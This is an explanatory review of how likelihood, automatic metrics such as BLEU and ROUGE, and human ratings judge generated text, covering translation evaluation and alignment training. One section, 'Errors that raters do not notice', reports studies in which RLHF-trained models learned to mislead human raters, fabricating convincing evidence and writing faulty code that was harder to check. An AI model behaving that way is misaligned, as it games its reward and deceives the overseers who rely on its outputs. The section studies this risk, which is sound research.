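# When likelihood and automatic metrics diverge from human judgments of quality

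## Likelihood, metrics and human judgment: the three ways of scoring text

Text generation is the use of a computer program to produce text, such as a translation, an article summary or an answer to a question. People are the final judges of this text because it is meant for them to read, but their judgment costs money and takes time. Developers therefore score most text by the probability that a statistical model assigns to it, or with an automatic metric, which is a program that scores generated text without asking a person. Any score that stands in for human judgment in this way is a proxy signal. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (Gao, Sicilia and Shi, 2026) describes human evaluation as reliable but expensive, and automatic metrics as easy to scale but often biased.

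Developers also train models to produce text that gets high scores, so the quality of that text depends on how closely the scores match the human judgments they stand in for.

### One sentence, two translations

Suppose a German contract contains the sentence "Der Vertrag tritt am 1. Mai in Kraft." A professional translator writes "The contract takes effect on 1 May." A human-written translation of this kind, kept for comparison with a program's output, is a reference. Two translation systems produce these candidates:

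- Translation A: "The agreement comes into force on May 1."
- Translation B: "The contract takes effect on 1 March."

Anyone who reads both languages can see that A is right and B has the wrong month. A crude metric that counts shared words ranks B above A, because six of B's seven words occur in the reference and only four of A's eight do. A translation model can also give each candidate a probability. The probabilities and human scores below are illustrative.

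| Score | Translation A | Translation B |
|---|---|---|
| Probability under a translation model | 0.012 | 0.0005 |
| Share of words that occur in the reference | 0.50 | 0.86 |
| Human score, from 0 to 100 | 95 | 30 |

In this case the probabilities agree with the human scores and the metric does not. Other sentences, or another model, could easily reverse that.

### Likelihood, cross-entropy and perplexity

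*Language Models* (Serrano, Brumbaugh and Smith, 2023) defines a token as the base unit into which a language model splits its text, either a word or a piece of a word. The usual way to build the list of tokens is to start with single characters and repeatedly add the most frequent adjacent pair as a new token, until the list reaches a chosen size. Common words end up as one token and rare words as several.

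Given some text, a language model produces a probability for every token on its list, namely the chance that this token comes next. The probability of a whole text is the product of these next-token probabilities:

P(x₁, …, x_T) = P(x₁) × P(x₂ | x₁) × … × P(x_T | x₁, …, x_T₋₁)

A translation model does the same with the source sentence as an additional input.

The probabilities depend on the model's parameters, which are adjustable numbers. A large model has billions of them. Maximum-likelihood training adjusts them to make the training text as probable as possible. In practice, developers minimize the negative log-likelihood, the sum of −log P over the tokens (Lambert, 2025, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*). The training program uses calculus to find a small change to each parameter that would lower this sum, makes all the changes at once, and repeats the step on new text. The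 average of −log P per token is the cross-entropy, and perplexity is its exponential.

The reference translation serves for a short calculation. Treat each word as one token, leave out the full stop, and suppose that the model gives the seven words these probabilities: "The" 0.9, "contract" 0.5, "takes" 0.2, "effect" 0.9, "on" 0.8, "1" 0.4 and "May" 0.95. Their product is about 0.025. The negative natural logarithms run from 0.05 for "May" to 1.61 for "takes" and add up to 3.70. Dividing by seven gives a cross-entropy of 0.53, and e to the power 0.53 gives a perplexity of 1.70. On average, then, the model was about as uncertain as if it had been choosing among 1.7 equally likely tokens. A perfect prediction would give a perplexity of 1. A model that spread its probability evenly over 50,000 tokens would have a perplexity of 50,000. (Translation B follows the reference up to its last word.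 The model gives "March" a probability of only 0.02, which is how the total in the table falls to 0.0005.)

A model that has memorized a text will predict it almost perfectly, so likelihood is a useful measure of a model only when the text is new to it. Researchers therefore use held-out likelihood, the probability a model gives to human text outside its training data. They usually report it as average log-probability per token or as perplexity, where lower perplexity means better prediction.

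People use "likelihood" both for scoring a model on human text and for scoring a candidate translation, as in the table. The calculation is the same, but a result about one use does not automatically apply to the other.

Likelihood has a technical advantage over the other scores because a tiny change in the parameters produces only a tiny change in the probabilities, so calculus can find the direction of improvement. Serrano and colleagues point out that most evaluation scores lack this property. A tiny change in the parameters usually leaves a word-overlap score such as BLEU the same, but the score can jump when the change alters a word in the output. Human judgments have no usable gradient either.

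The drawback is that cross-entropy does not account for how serious an error is. In the example, the model gave the verb "takes" a probability of 0.2, for a loss of 1.61. The loss would have been the same if the model had given "May" that probability, although the parties to the contract care a great deal about the date and hardly at all about the verb. Training also differs from use. During maximum-likelihood training, the model always predicts the next token after correct human text, but in use it must continue its own output, including any mistakes. Gehrmann (2025), in *Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat*, notes that developers also evaluate such a model with metrics other than the cross-entropy they trained it on.

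### Metrics and their agreement with people

Many metrics compare an output with a reference. The oldest still in wide use, BLEU for translation and ROUGE for summaries, count overlapping words and phrases. Newer ones such as COMET are neural networks trained on human ratings. When there is no reference, a program can score a translation against the source text alone, which is called quality estimation.

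Researchers test a metric by comparing its scores with human ones. The annual Conference on Machine Translation (WMT) runs a contest that does this. In the 2026 edition, WMT26 (2026), each test item contains a source text, translations of it by several systems and, for most language pairs, a reference. Entrants submit a predicted score for every translation. Human annotators mark the errors in each translation and then score it from 0 to 100, and the organizers rank the entrants by how well their predictions correlate with those scores. A correlation ranges from −1 to 1. It is 1 when the two sets of scores rise together along a straight line, near 0 when they have little or no linear relationship, and −1 when one falls along a straight line as the other rises.

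The comparison can take place at two levels. Segment-level agreement is how well a metric orders individual outputs as people do, where a segment is a sentence or a short passage. System-level agreement is how well it orders whole systems, after one has averaged each system's scores over all segments. An invented case with two systems and three sentences shows how far apart the levels can lie:

| | Sentence 1 | Sentence 2 | Sentence 3 | Average |
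|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human score, system P | 90 | 70 | 80 | 80 |
| Human score, system Q | 80 | 60 | 40 | 60 |
| Metric score, system P | 0.6 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.7 |
| Metric score, system Q | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.5 |

The metric's averages correctly rank P as the better system, but on individual sentences the metric scores the worse translation higher two times out of three. Averaging hides these errors, so researchers report sentence-level and system-level results separately. *Hy-MT3* (2026), a paper on a family of translation models, scores its own evaluation program once on segments and once on systems, using a different formula for each, and then averages the two scores.

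Which level of agreement matters depends on how the score will be used. Gehrmann ties system-level agreement to leaderboards, where readers need to trust the order of the systems. Segment-level agreement matters for methods such as direct preference optimization, which trains a model on pairs of outputs, one preferred and one rejected. Each comparison is used directly as a training signal instead of being averaged over a test set.

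Averaging also has a limit, which the notation of Gao and colleagues makes clear. Let Y₁ and Y₂ be the human scores of two systems' outputs on the same segment. The quantity of interest is the expected difference

δ = E[Y₁ − Y₂]

A metric F estimates the difference in quality between two systems by averaging F(X₁) − F(X₂) over M segments, where X₁ and X₂ are the systems' outputs. The variance of that average shrinks in proportion to 1/M, so the estimate becomes very steady with thousands of segments, but its bias doesn't shrink. If a metric marks down paraphrases, a larger test will repeat the error and make the wrong answer look more certain. Gao and colleagues propose correcting the metric's average with a small sample of human scores.

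### How alignment training uses these scores

Alignment training turns a model that continues text into one that responds as people want. It usually has four steps, each relying on one of the scores above or on something fitted to human judgment.

Developers first pretrain a model by maximum likelihood on a very large body of text, mostly from the web. The resulting base model continues whatever text it receives. In Lambert's example, a base model given a question about the capital of France might continue with the same question about Germany and Italy. Developers then fine-tune the model on demonstrations, which are example prompts with good responses. Fine-tuning uses the same negative log-likelihood loss, but usually only on the tokens of the response.

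Next, people compare pairs of responses to the same prompt, and developers fit a reward model to these choices. The model takes a prompt and a response and produces a single number, called a preference score, which is higher for responses that people would tend to prefer. A reward model is therefore effectively an automatic metric built for training. "Preference score" can also mean the rate at which raters prefer one output to another.

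In the last step, reinforcement learning, the language model writes responses, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring responses more probable. The model receives a score for the whole response rather than text to imitate. The algorithm does not need to differentiate the score, so reinforcement learning can use signals that plain gradient descent cannot. For InstructGPT, the 2022 OpenAI model whose training recipe became standard, Lambert reports about 10,000 demonstrations, 33,000 prompts for the reward model and 31,000 for reinforcement learning.

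Since the reward model is only a proxy, developers add a penalty for moving too far from the starting point. The measure of movement is the KL divergence (short for Kullback–Leibler):

KL(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(x) log [P(x) / Q(x)]

Here P is the model in training and Q is the reference model, a frozen copy from before reinforcement learning (unrelated to a reference translation). The divergence is computed by drawing texts from the new model, measuring how much more probable each one is under the new model than under the old on a log scale, and taking the average. If the two models are identical, the result is zero. Suppose the old model split its probability evenly between "contract" and "agreement", and the new one gives them 0.9 and 0.1. The divergence is 0.9 × log(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × log(0.1/0.5), or about 0.37. With the models swapped it is about 0.51, so KL divergence is not a true distance, although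 practitioners often call it one. In the direction that developers normally use for the penalty, it is large when the new model often writes text that was very improbable under the old one.

The full objective is then to maximize

E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where r is the reward model's score for response y to prompt x, π the model in training and π_ref the reference model. A large β keeps the model near its starting point, and a small β leaves it freer to chase reward.

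Training recipes have become more elaborate since 2022. According to Lambert, leading developers now run many rounds of training, and some train separate specialist models before merging their skills into one. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, where the reward comes from checking an answer to, for example, a mathematics problem, has become a large part of the work. There is usually no such check for whether a translation is good or a summary is readable, so training for these qualities still has to rely on some model of human preference. Most implementations also keep the KL penalty.

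### Three uses of a score

The same score can be used to monitor progress, to choose between systems or outputs, or to train a model. How much error is acceptable depends on the use. To see why, we can write a metric's score as F = Y + b, where Y is true quality and b is the error, all on the same scale.

Monitoring can tolerate the largest gap between a metric and quality. A developer who runs one metric on successive versions of one system looks only at changes in F. If the metric scores every version ten points too low, b is constant and cancels, so the change in F equals the change in quality.

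Choosing between systems requires a more reliable metric, because b must be about equal for systems that may write quite differently. A word-overlap score penalizes a system that paraphrases freely, as in Translation A, relative to one that happens to share the reference translator's habits. Choosing among several outputs for one sentence is harder still, because no averaging reduces the error on each text. One WMT26 task is a practical version of this problem. Entrants must pick out the translations that contain no errors and so could be published without further human work.

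A metric that compares systems fairly may stop doing so once some of them use it, or a similar metric, to select their outputs. Some translation systems generate many candidates and keep the one with the best quality-estimation score. Others use minimum Bayes risk decoding, which keeps the candidate most similar on average to the rest, as measured by a metric. *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (2025) warns that its automatic ranking may favor both kinds of system and that the later human ranking will supersede it.

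Training is the most demanding use of a score, because the score shapes the texts. Anything that raises b earns as much reward as something that raises Y. In the contract example, a system trained on shared words would get 0.86 for a translation with the wrong month and 0.50 for a correct one. For training, b must stay small on texts that do not exist yet, including any odd ones that training produces by pushing F upward. A good correlation on existing outputs cannot establish that. Gehrmann cites Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target, and concludes that people who build metrics and people who build reward models should share methods without letting either kind of score replace the other.

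Maximum-likelihood training is a partial exception. It scores the model on human-written text, which the model cannot alter, so the model cannot raise its score by writing something strange. Its weakness is that predicting what people write is different from producing what they would want to read.

A score that is valid for one use may not be valid for another, which raises two questions. The first is what past comparisons of metrics with human judgments teach about choosing a signal to train on. Researchers have made these comparisons for translation for more than twenty years and for summaries for nearly as long, but mostly to monitor systems and choose between them. The second question is when likelihood and preference scores disagree, and which of them, if either, to trust. It arises because alignment training first teaches a model to make human text probable and then to earn a high preference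 score.

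## How human judgments of quality are collected, and how reliable they are

A human rating depends on who gives it, what they see alongside the text, and the form they fill in. Translation researchers have repeatedly changed all three since the 1960s, and the changes have sometimes reversed the ranking of systems.

### The main protocols

Suppose a system translates the earlier German contract sentence, "Der Vertrag tritt am 1. Mai in Kraft.", as "The contract comes in force on 1 March". The month is wrong, "in force" should be "into force", and the full stop is missing.

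The oldest approach rates a translation on adequacy, which is how much of the source's meaning it keeps, and fluency, which is how well it reads. *Experts, Errors, and Context* (Freitag, Foster and colleagues, 2021) traces the pair to a 1966 report on machine translation, which called them fidelity and intelligibility. At the first WMT evaluation, in 2006, the contest's own participants gave both ratings on five-point scales. A translation that reads well but loses much of the source's meaning might get 2 for adequacy and 4 for fluency.

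In direct assessment, the official WMT method from 2017, raters give each translation one score from 0 to 100, mainly for adequacy. Earlier experiments had suggested that raters are more consistent on a continuous scale, and that fluency ratings mostly follow adequacy ratings. Because some raters are stricter than others, the organizers standardize each score by subtracting the rater's average and dividing by the rater's standard deviation. A 70 from someone who averages 50 with a standard deviation of 20 then counts the same as an 85 from someone who averages 75 with a standard deviation of 10.

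Raters who can't read the source language have to judge a translation by comparing it with a reference. They are easier to recruit, but they may mark down a good translation for differing from the reference. *Reassessing Claims of Human Parity and Super-Human Performance in Machine Translation* (2020) raises this problem for the 2019 German–English contest, in which raters used one human translation as the reference for judging both the machine systems and a second human translation. Any penalty for differing from the reference would have helped the best machine system match the second human translation.

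Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM) replaces the overall impression with a list of errors. A trained annotator highlights each error in the context of the whole document, then assigns it a category, such as mistranslation or grammar, and a severity. Major errors may confuse or mislead the reader. Minor ones are noticeable but do not change the meaning. Freitag and colleagues used these penalties:

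| Error | Penalty |
|---|---|
| Segment too garbled for anyone to list its errors | 25 |
| Any other major error | 5 |
| Minor punctuation error | 0.1 |
| Any other minor error | 1 |
| Neutral remark, such as a matter of taste | 0 |

For the contract translation, an annotator might mark "March" as a major mistranslation, "in force" as a minor grammar error and the missing full stop as a minor punctuation error. The penalty is 5 + 1 + 0.1 = 6.1. If two other annotators give penalties of 5 and 6, the segment's score is the average of the three, 5.7. Scores range from 0 for a perfect segment to 25 for the worst possible, since annotators mark at most five errors.

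Freitag and colleagues chose the weight of 5 after trying values from 1 to 10, because it best combined a stable ranking of systems with the ability to tell them apart. The MQM standard recommends 10, and a law firm might reasonably give a wrong date an even higher weight.

Error Span Annotation (ESA) is a cheaper compromise. The annotator highlights errors, marks each as major or minor without assigning it a category, and then scores the translation from 0 to 100. The score isn't calculated from the highlights, but the annotator has searched for errors before choosing it. *Contrastive ESA* (Zouhar, Grundkiewicz and colleagues, 2026) describes ESA as a balance between depth and cost.

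In pairwise preference, the rater sees two outputs and picks the better one. WMT relied on rankings of this general kind from 2008 to 2016, and chatbot developers still do, largely because no accepted absolute scale exists for a chatbot's answer. The choices provide an order without distances, so a statistical model has to supply the distances. A common one gives each system a strength s and assumes that

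P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(s_A − s_B))

If A beats B three times out of four, their strengths differ by ln 3, or about 1.10. If B beats C equally often, the model places A 2.20 above C and predicts that A will beat C 90 percent of the time. These strengths measure only relative quality, so two terrible translations can produce the same record of wins as two excellent ones.

### Professionals and crowd workers

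The choice of raters came into dispute in 2018, after researchers at Microsoft claimed human parity for Chinese–English news translation. Bilingual crowd workers had given Microsoft's system and a professional translator direct-assessment scores that did not differ significantly. *A Set of Recommendations for Assessing Human-Machine Parity in Language Translation* (2020) points out that these raters judged sentences without the surrounding text, so they could not detect errors that only the context reveals. In a re-evaluation, *Attaining the Unattainable?* (2018), professional translators agreed with each other more than non-experts did and saw a wider gap between the human and machine translations. For texts originally written in Chinese, the human translations were significantly better.

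Freitag and colleagues, at Google Research, then checked the official WMT ratings on a far larger scale. They used the 2020 test sets, which had 1,418 segments for English–German and 2,000 for Chinese–English, and ten translations of each set, including both machine and human translations. Six professional translators per language pair annotated the translations with MQM, three to a segment, producing more than 100,000 segment annotations. The original ratings came from a mix of researchers and translators for English–German and from crowd workers for Chinese–English. After quality control, an average of less than one rating per segment was left.

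The two rankings for English–German were as follows, with a lower MQM score being better:

| Translation | WMT rank | MQM rank | MQM score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human B | 1 | 1 | 0.75 |
| Human A | 4 | 2 | 0.91 |
| Human P (paraphrase) | 10 | 3 | 1.41 |
| Tohoku-AIP-NTT | 3 | 4 | 2.02 |
| OPPO | 2 | 5 | 2.25 |
| eTranslation | 9 | 6 | 2.33 |
| Tencent | 6 | 7 | 2.35 |
| Huoshan | 7 | 8 | 2.45 |
| Online-B | 5 | 9 | 2.48 |
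| Online-A | 8 | 10 | 2.99 |

Linguists wrote the Human P translation by paraphrasing an existing reference as freely as they could. The WMT raters ranked it last, but the professionals ranked it above every machine translation. Freitag and colleagues think that less experienced raters prefer literal translations because they are easier to check. In Chinese–English, the crowd ranked a professional's translation last of nine, while the experts ranked it second of ten. The crowd's and experts' rankings of the systems for that language pair were negatively correlated.

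These comparisons change both the raters and the form. To separate the two effects, Freitag and colleagues also had crowd workers and a different group of professionals use the same simple scale, from 0 to 6. On English–German, the best and worst translations were only 0.46 points apart for the crowd and 1.84 points apart for the professionals. The professionals' ranking on this scale almost matched the MQM ranking, so expertise contributed more to ranking the systems than the elaborate form did. The form still mattered for individual segments, where the two expert methods agreed only moderately, with a correlation of about 0.5.

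Automatic metrics also looked more accurate when judged against the new ratings. Freitag and colleagues used Kendall's tau, a correlation that compares two rankings pair by pair. On English–German systems, the metrics averaged 0.64 against the professional translators' ratings and 0.44 against the official WMT ratings. Almost every metric ranked the systems more like the translators did than the official human ratings did.

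That result covers only machine translations, and only seven systems for English–German. When Freitag and colleagues added the human translations, the metrics' average correlation with the experts' judgments fell from 0.64 to 0.12. The experts clearly preferred the human translations, but the metrics mostly did not reflect their quality. Those metrics would have badly misled a developer who used them to decide whether machine translation had caught up with human translation.

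### Current practice at WMT

Professional annotators also differ in how strictly they rate. In the MQM data, the average penalty per segment ranged from 1.69 to 2.45 among the six English–German annotators, although each rated a similar amount of output from every system. For Chinese–English, it ranged from 3.50 to 6.27. Much of the effect of these differences is removed if the same person rates the same passages from all systems. Even so, Freitag and colleagues estimated that a ranking close to their full result (an expected tau of 0.9) would need about 950 ratings per system for English–German and 3,700 for Chinese–English.

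By 2025, WMT had moved to professional annotators and whole documents. *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) covers 60 systems and 30 language pairs. Half of the pairs had a human evaluation, which used MQM for two pairs and ESA for the rest. The organizers also selected harder source texts, because strong systems are hard to tell apart on easy ones.

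In Contrastive ESA, annotators see several translations of the same document side by side, mark the errors in each, and score each one from 0 to 100 in steps of five. According to the scale's written descriptions, a translation at 85 or above needs little or no proofreading, and one at 20 or below needs complete retranslation. Zouhar, Grundkiewicz and colleagues tested the method with professional translators on ten English–Japanese translations of the WMT25 texts. Showing three translations at once instead of one cut the average time per segment from 77.8 to 53.7 seconds. The average gap between two annotators' scores for the same translation fell from 20.0 to 17.0 points. Annotators did not become more consistent with themselves, as their repeated scores differed by 9.7 points with one translation on screen and 10.5 with three. Being shown beside a strong translation typically lowered a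 translation's score by about half a point.

A 17-point gap is large compared with the differences between good systems. With one translation on screen, the top five averages were all between 75.5 and 80.4. Researchers can tell such systems apart only by averaging over many segments.

In the same experiment, human translation did not have the clear lead found in 2020. The professional translation ranked fifth of ten when annotators saw one version at a time and third when they saw three. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and a WMT25 entry called Algharb ranked above it both times. The test covered only 97 segments in one language pair, but its annotators were professionals, so the use of crowd workers cannot explain the result.

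For the 2026 contest, WMT (2026) announced a contrastive evaluation in which people would judge all systems except obviously broken ones. *WMT26 General MT shared task*, an announcement to participants (Kocmi, 2026), ruled out using metrics to exclude systems beforehand. This avoids circularity, because WMT uses the human scores to test metrics, and a metric that helps select the systems also helps select its own test data. The organizers also planned no preliminary automatic ranking and, for many language pairs, no human reference. According to WMT26, any references would be machine translations that people had corrected or that had passed an automatic selection and review.

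To keep the cost manageable, the plan relied on dynamic sampling, which gives weaker systems fewer and fewer annotations. Zouhar, Kreutzer and colleagues (2026) work out the theory in *Dynamically Allocating Evaluation Effort for Model Ranking*. All systems first receive the same small batch of judgments. After that, one of their methods chooses the next system with probability proportional to 1/rank, so the current leader gets four times as many new judgments as the fourth-place system. They prove that this is optimal if the scores of all systems are equally noisy and if errors near the top of the ranking matter more, in proportion to 1/rank². Because the noise is not equal in practice, they also propose a method for finding the pairs whose order is most uncertain. *Hy-MT3* cites the findings paper from the 2026 contest under the subtitle "Contrastive dynamic human evaluation at scale".

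### Errors that raters do not notice

People who rate a chatbot's answers often have no source text to check them against, as translation annotators do, and checking facts takes effort. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) measured how much different kinds of error affect an overall rating. One group of crowd workers marked ten kinds of error in 900 outputs, mostly summaries, product descriptions and how-to answers from four language models. A different group rated the same outputs from 1 to 5. Refusing a reasonable request lowered the rating most, while factual errors and statements that misrepresented the request affected it much less.

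In a second experiment, hidden instructions made the models write either cautiously or authoritatively. Hosking and colleagues annotated a sample of the outputs themselves to estimate the true error rates. Leaving out refusals, they obtained these percentages of outputs with a factual error:

| Tone requested | Found by crowd workers | Found by the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
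| No instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Authoritative | 2.2% | 24.6% |

More assertive answers had a higher true error rate, but crowd workers reported fewer errors in them. Cautious answers were often shorter and contained fewer claims that could be wrong, which explains part of the rise in true errors but not the fall in reported ones. The researchers were not neutral experts, as they knew their own hypothesis, but that alone is unlikely to explain the elevenfold gap between their error rate and the crowd's for authoritative answers. Assertiveness also correlated at 0.68 with overall quality ratings. A reward model fitted to such ratings could therefore learn to favor a confident tone, although the correlation does not establish whether assertiveness causes higher ratings or the reverse.

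Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, studied how well raters judge a model's outputs after it has trained on an imperfect imitation of their judgment. In one task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice, and raters had the passage and only three minutes to judge the answer. In the other, the model wrote a program, and raters had ten minutes to test it. After reinforcement learning, raters approved 6 to 14 percentage points more outputs, while the share of correct outputs barely changed. On the passage questions, the share of wrong answers they accepted rose from 41 to 65 percent with one reward model and from 47 to 70 percent with another. The share of incorrect programs they accepted rose from 30 to 48 percent. Raters spent about as much time as before, or slightly more. The trained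 models fabricated more convincing evidence, and their faulty programs were harder to read and more often passed the raters' own tests.

It is unclear how often ordinary training has this effect. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code and found that the reward models for the passage task never saw the passage. The model being trained saw so little of it that 86 to 88 percent of the questions were unanswerable. Under these conditions, training could hardly reward correct answers, but it could still reward persuasive ones. When they supplied the full text and used a newer model in one of the three setups, accuracy rose from 49 to 72 percent and the reward hacking disappeared. When they kept the newer model but removed most of the text again, accuracy stayed near chance, but the reward hacking was still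 absent.

Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human study, and their criticism does not undermine its main result, that raters under time pressure accepted more wrong answers from models trained on a reward that ignored correctness. Wen and colleagues also report a matching control, in which models trained on actual correctness misled raters far less. The risk of misleading raters therefore seems to depend on how well the reward model can check answers, and it would be greatest where neither the reward model nor the rater can verify them.

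### When a metric and a person disagree

Some metrics now predict human ratings about as well as another human does. In *Has Machine Translation Evaluation Achieved Human Parity?*, Proietti, Perrella and Navigli (2025) ranked human annotators alongside metrics by how well each agreed with other human judgments. They found that the best metrics often ranked level with the annotators or higher.

Predicting human ratings better than another human does is weaker evidence of a metric's accuracy than it sounds, because random error in the ratings could produce this result on its own. Suppose each rater's score is the true quality plus independent noise, and the noise varies as much as the quality does. Two raters will then correlate at 0.5, and a perfect measure of quality would correlate with either of them at √0.5, or about 0.71. A metric that reaches 0.6 beats the second rater but is still imperfect.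 The calculation also assumes that raters make unrelated mistakes. If they all overlook errors in confident prose, a metric that has learned to overlook them too will agree with the raters very well.

When a metric and a human rater disagree, either may be wrong. Most metrics were wrong about the human translations of 2020. The best evidence that a metric is wrong is that several careful annotators, working separately, reach the same verdict and can point to the words that justify it. When the rater is wrong, the verdict tends to change after someone with more time, more expertise or access to the source looks again, as it did for Human P.

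Sometimes a metric and human annotators disagree because they measure different qualities. WMT26 attaches instructions to each text, such as to use a formal tone or certain terms, and its annotators count a failure to follow them as an error. A metric that compares only the source and the translation may accurately measure whether the meaning is preserved, yet give a high score to a translation that annotators mark down. Better raters cannot resolve this kind of disagreement, so the developer has to decide which quality the score should measure.

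To tell these cases apart, researchers can give professionals the outputs where metric scores and human ratings differ most, and have them mark errors without a tight time limit. Outputs where the scores and ratings agree need a smaller check of the same kind, because a metric and a hurried rater can make the same mistake. This is especially likely when the metric is a reward model trained on hurried ratings.

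## Word-overlap scores: BLEU in translation and ROUGE in summarization

IBM researchers introduced the word-overlap score BLEU (Bilingual Evaluation Understudy) in 2002, and it became the standard metric for machine translation. ROUGE followed two years later for summaries. Both rest on the assumption that a text resembling a good human text is probably good. That assumption has been useful for more than twenty years, mainly for comparing versions of one system, but it fails in several ways that matter when ranking very different systems or training on the score.

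### How BLEU works

BLEU counts n-grams, which are runs of n consecutive words. "The cat is" contains three 1-grams, two 2-grams and one 3-gram. For each length n, the program calculates a precision, the share of the output's n-grams that also occur in the reference:

p_n = matching n-grams in the output / all n-grams in the output

An n-gram counts as a match at most as many times as it occurs in the reference. Without this limit, called clipping, the output "the the the the the the the" would have perfect 1-gram precision against the reference "the cat is on the mat". The reference contains "the" only twice, so clipping cuts the precision to 2/7. With several references, the limit is the n-gram's highest count in any one of them.

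The precisions are then combined into one score:

BLEU = BP × exp(w₁ log p₁ + … + w_N log p_N)

BLEU normally uses n-grams of up to four words (N = 4) and gives each length the same weight, w = 1/N. The exponential is then the geometric mean of the precisions, which is low if any one of them is low, so an output needs matching phrases as well as matching words to score well.

BP is the brevity penalty. Precision alone would reward very short outputs, since "the cat" contains nothing that is missing from the reference. If c is the length of the output and r the length of the reference, then

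BP = 1 if c > r, and e^(1 − r/c) if c ≤ r

For "the cat", c is 2 and r is 6, so the penalty multiplies the score by e^−2, or about 0.14.

Now compare two longer outputs with the same reference, "the cat is on the mat", using n-grams of up to two words:

| | "The cat is not on the mat" | "A cat sits on the mat" |
|---|---|---|
| Matching 1-grams | 6 of 7 | 4 of 6 |
| Matching 2-grams | 4 of 6 | 2 of 5 |
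| Brevity penalty | 1 | 1 |
| BLEU | √(6/7 × 4/6) ≈ 0.76 | √(4/6 × 2/5) ≈ 0.52 |

The first output contradicts the reference, yet it scores much higher than the second, which means nearly the same thing as the reference. Adding "not" introduces only one unmatched word, while changing "the" to "a" and "is" to "sits" introduces two. BLEU gives all words equal weight, so a mistaken negation lowers the score no more than a mismatched article does.

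With the usual maximum of four words, both outputs would score zero because neither shares a 4-gram with the reference. This often happens with single sentences, so developers add up the matches and the totals over a whole test set before dividing, which makes BLEU a score for a system's entire output. Versions for single sentences need an adjustment to avoid zeros.

### How ROUGE works

A summary should cover the main content of a text, so ROUGE was designed around recall, the share of the reference that the output recovers. Lin (2004), in *ROUGE*, defined several variants. The simplest is

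ROUGE-N = matching n-grams / all n-grams in the reference

ROUGE-L uses the longest common subsequence (LCS), the longest series of words that occurs in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. For a reference of m words and an output of n words,

R = LCS / m

P = LCS / n

ROUGE-L = (1 + β²)RP / (R + β²P)

A larger β gives more weight to the recall R and less to the precision P. In the summarization contests where Lin tested the metric, β was so large that only recall counted. Later papers often set β to 1, which weights recall and precision equally.

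Lin illustrates the difference with the reference "police killed the gunman". The outputs "police kill the gunman" and "the gunman kill police" each share one 2-gram with it, so ROUGE-2 gives them the same score. ROUGE-L with β = 1 gives the first 0.75 and the second 0.5, because the first keeps three of the reference's words in order and the second keeps only two.

Accounting for word order does not solve the problem in the cat example, though. "The cat is not on the mat" contains every word of the reference in the right order, so its ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-L recall are both 1. "A cat sits on the mat" gets 0.67 on both. Recall is even more lenient than BLEU here because it ignores the added "not".

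### Evidence from translation

The original evidence for BLEU was encouraging but small. In 2002, Papineni and colleagues at IBM showed that BLEU ranked five Chinese–English systems much as people did and could distinguish human translations from machine ones, according to *Re-evaluating the Role of BLEU in Machine Translation Research* (Callison-Burch, Osborne and Koehn, 2006). Annual evaluations by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) then compared BLEU's rankings with human ones. By 2006, conference papers routinely claimed better translation based on a higher BLEU score, without showing any example translations.

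Callison-Burch and colleagues set out to show that a higher score is neither necessary nor sufficient for a better translation. Their first argument is mathematical. BLEU puts no constraint on where in the output the matching n-grams occur. Wherever two neighboring words do not form a matching 2-gram, one can cut the output and shuffle the pieces without losing any matches. An output of k words with b matching 2-grams splits into k − b pieces, which allow

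(k − b)!

arrangements that score at least as well. The false sentence about the cat splits into "the cat is", "not" and "on the mat". That makes 3! = 6 arrangements, including "on the mat not the cat is", which still scores 0.76.

The number of arrangements grows very quickly with length and falls as outputs get closer to a reference. One output from the 2005 NIST evaluation had 18 words and punctuation marks and 10 matching 2-grams, so it had 8! = 40,320 arrangements. One of them begins "which will he was, when taken". Some other outputs had more than 10⁷³ arrangements. Human raters would not give all of these the same score. However, no working system produces such scrambles, and Callison-Burch and colleagues present the argument as theoretical.

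Their second argument comes from actual systems. In the Arabic–English part of the 2005 evaluation, people ranked one of seven entries first, but BLEU ranked it sixth. For one sentence about an Iranian minister's boycott of a conference, this entry used "will not attend" and "interfering" where a reference translation used "would boycott" and "meddling". Two judges gave its translation 5 and 4 out of 5 for adequacy. Another entry's muddled translation had slightly more matching words but got 3 and 2.

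English speakers had produced the entry by choosing among machine translations of each phrase and editing the result. The other six were fully automatic systems of the same statistical type, and most had been tuned to raise BLEU. Among those six, BLEU explained 87 percent of the variance in adequacy scores. Including the outlier lowered the figure to 14 percent.

To check that human editing was not the whole explanation, Callison-Burch and colleagues compared Systran, a translation program built on hand-written rules, with two statistical systems. They trained the weaker statistical system on only 1/64 of the available data so that its BLEU score would be just above Systran's. Three judges then rated 300 French–English translations from each system, and their ratings showed that BLEU had vastly underestimated Systran's quality. The statistical systems also had an advantage because their training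 text came from the same collection of European Parliament proceedings as the test sentences, so they could learn stock phrases that raised their BLEU scores.

A few striking cases cannot establish how often BLEU goes wrong. Reiter (2018), in *A Structured Review of the Validity of BLEU*, therefore borrowed a method from medicine, where researchers check whether a cheap measurement such as viral load predicts what happens to patients. He searched the main archive of computational linguistics papers and found 284 correlations between BLEU and human evaluations in 34 papers. He called a correlation high from 0.85 and medium from 0.70. His verdict depends on the use:

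- **Checking a translation system during development.** The evidence supports this. Most correlations for whole translation systems were medium or high.
- **Scoring individual translations.** The evidence does not support this, because the correlations were poor.
- **Evaluating other kinds of generated text.** The correlations were poor for whole systems as well as for single texts.
- **Proving in a paper that a method works.** BLEU should not be the main evidence, even in translation, because its agreement with people is too hard to predict.

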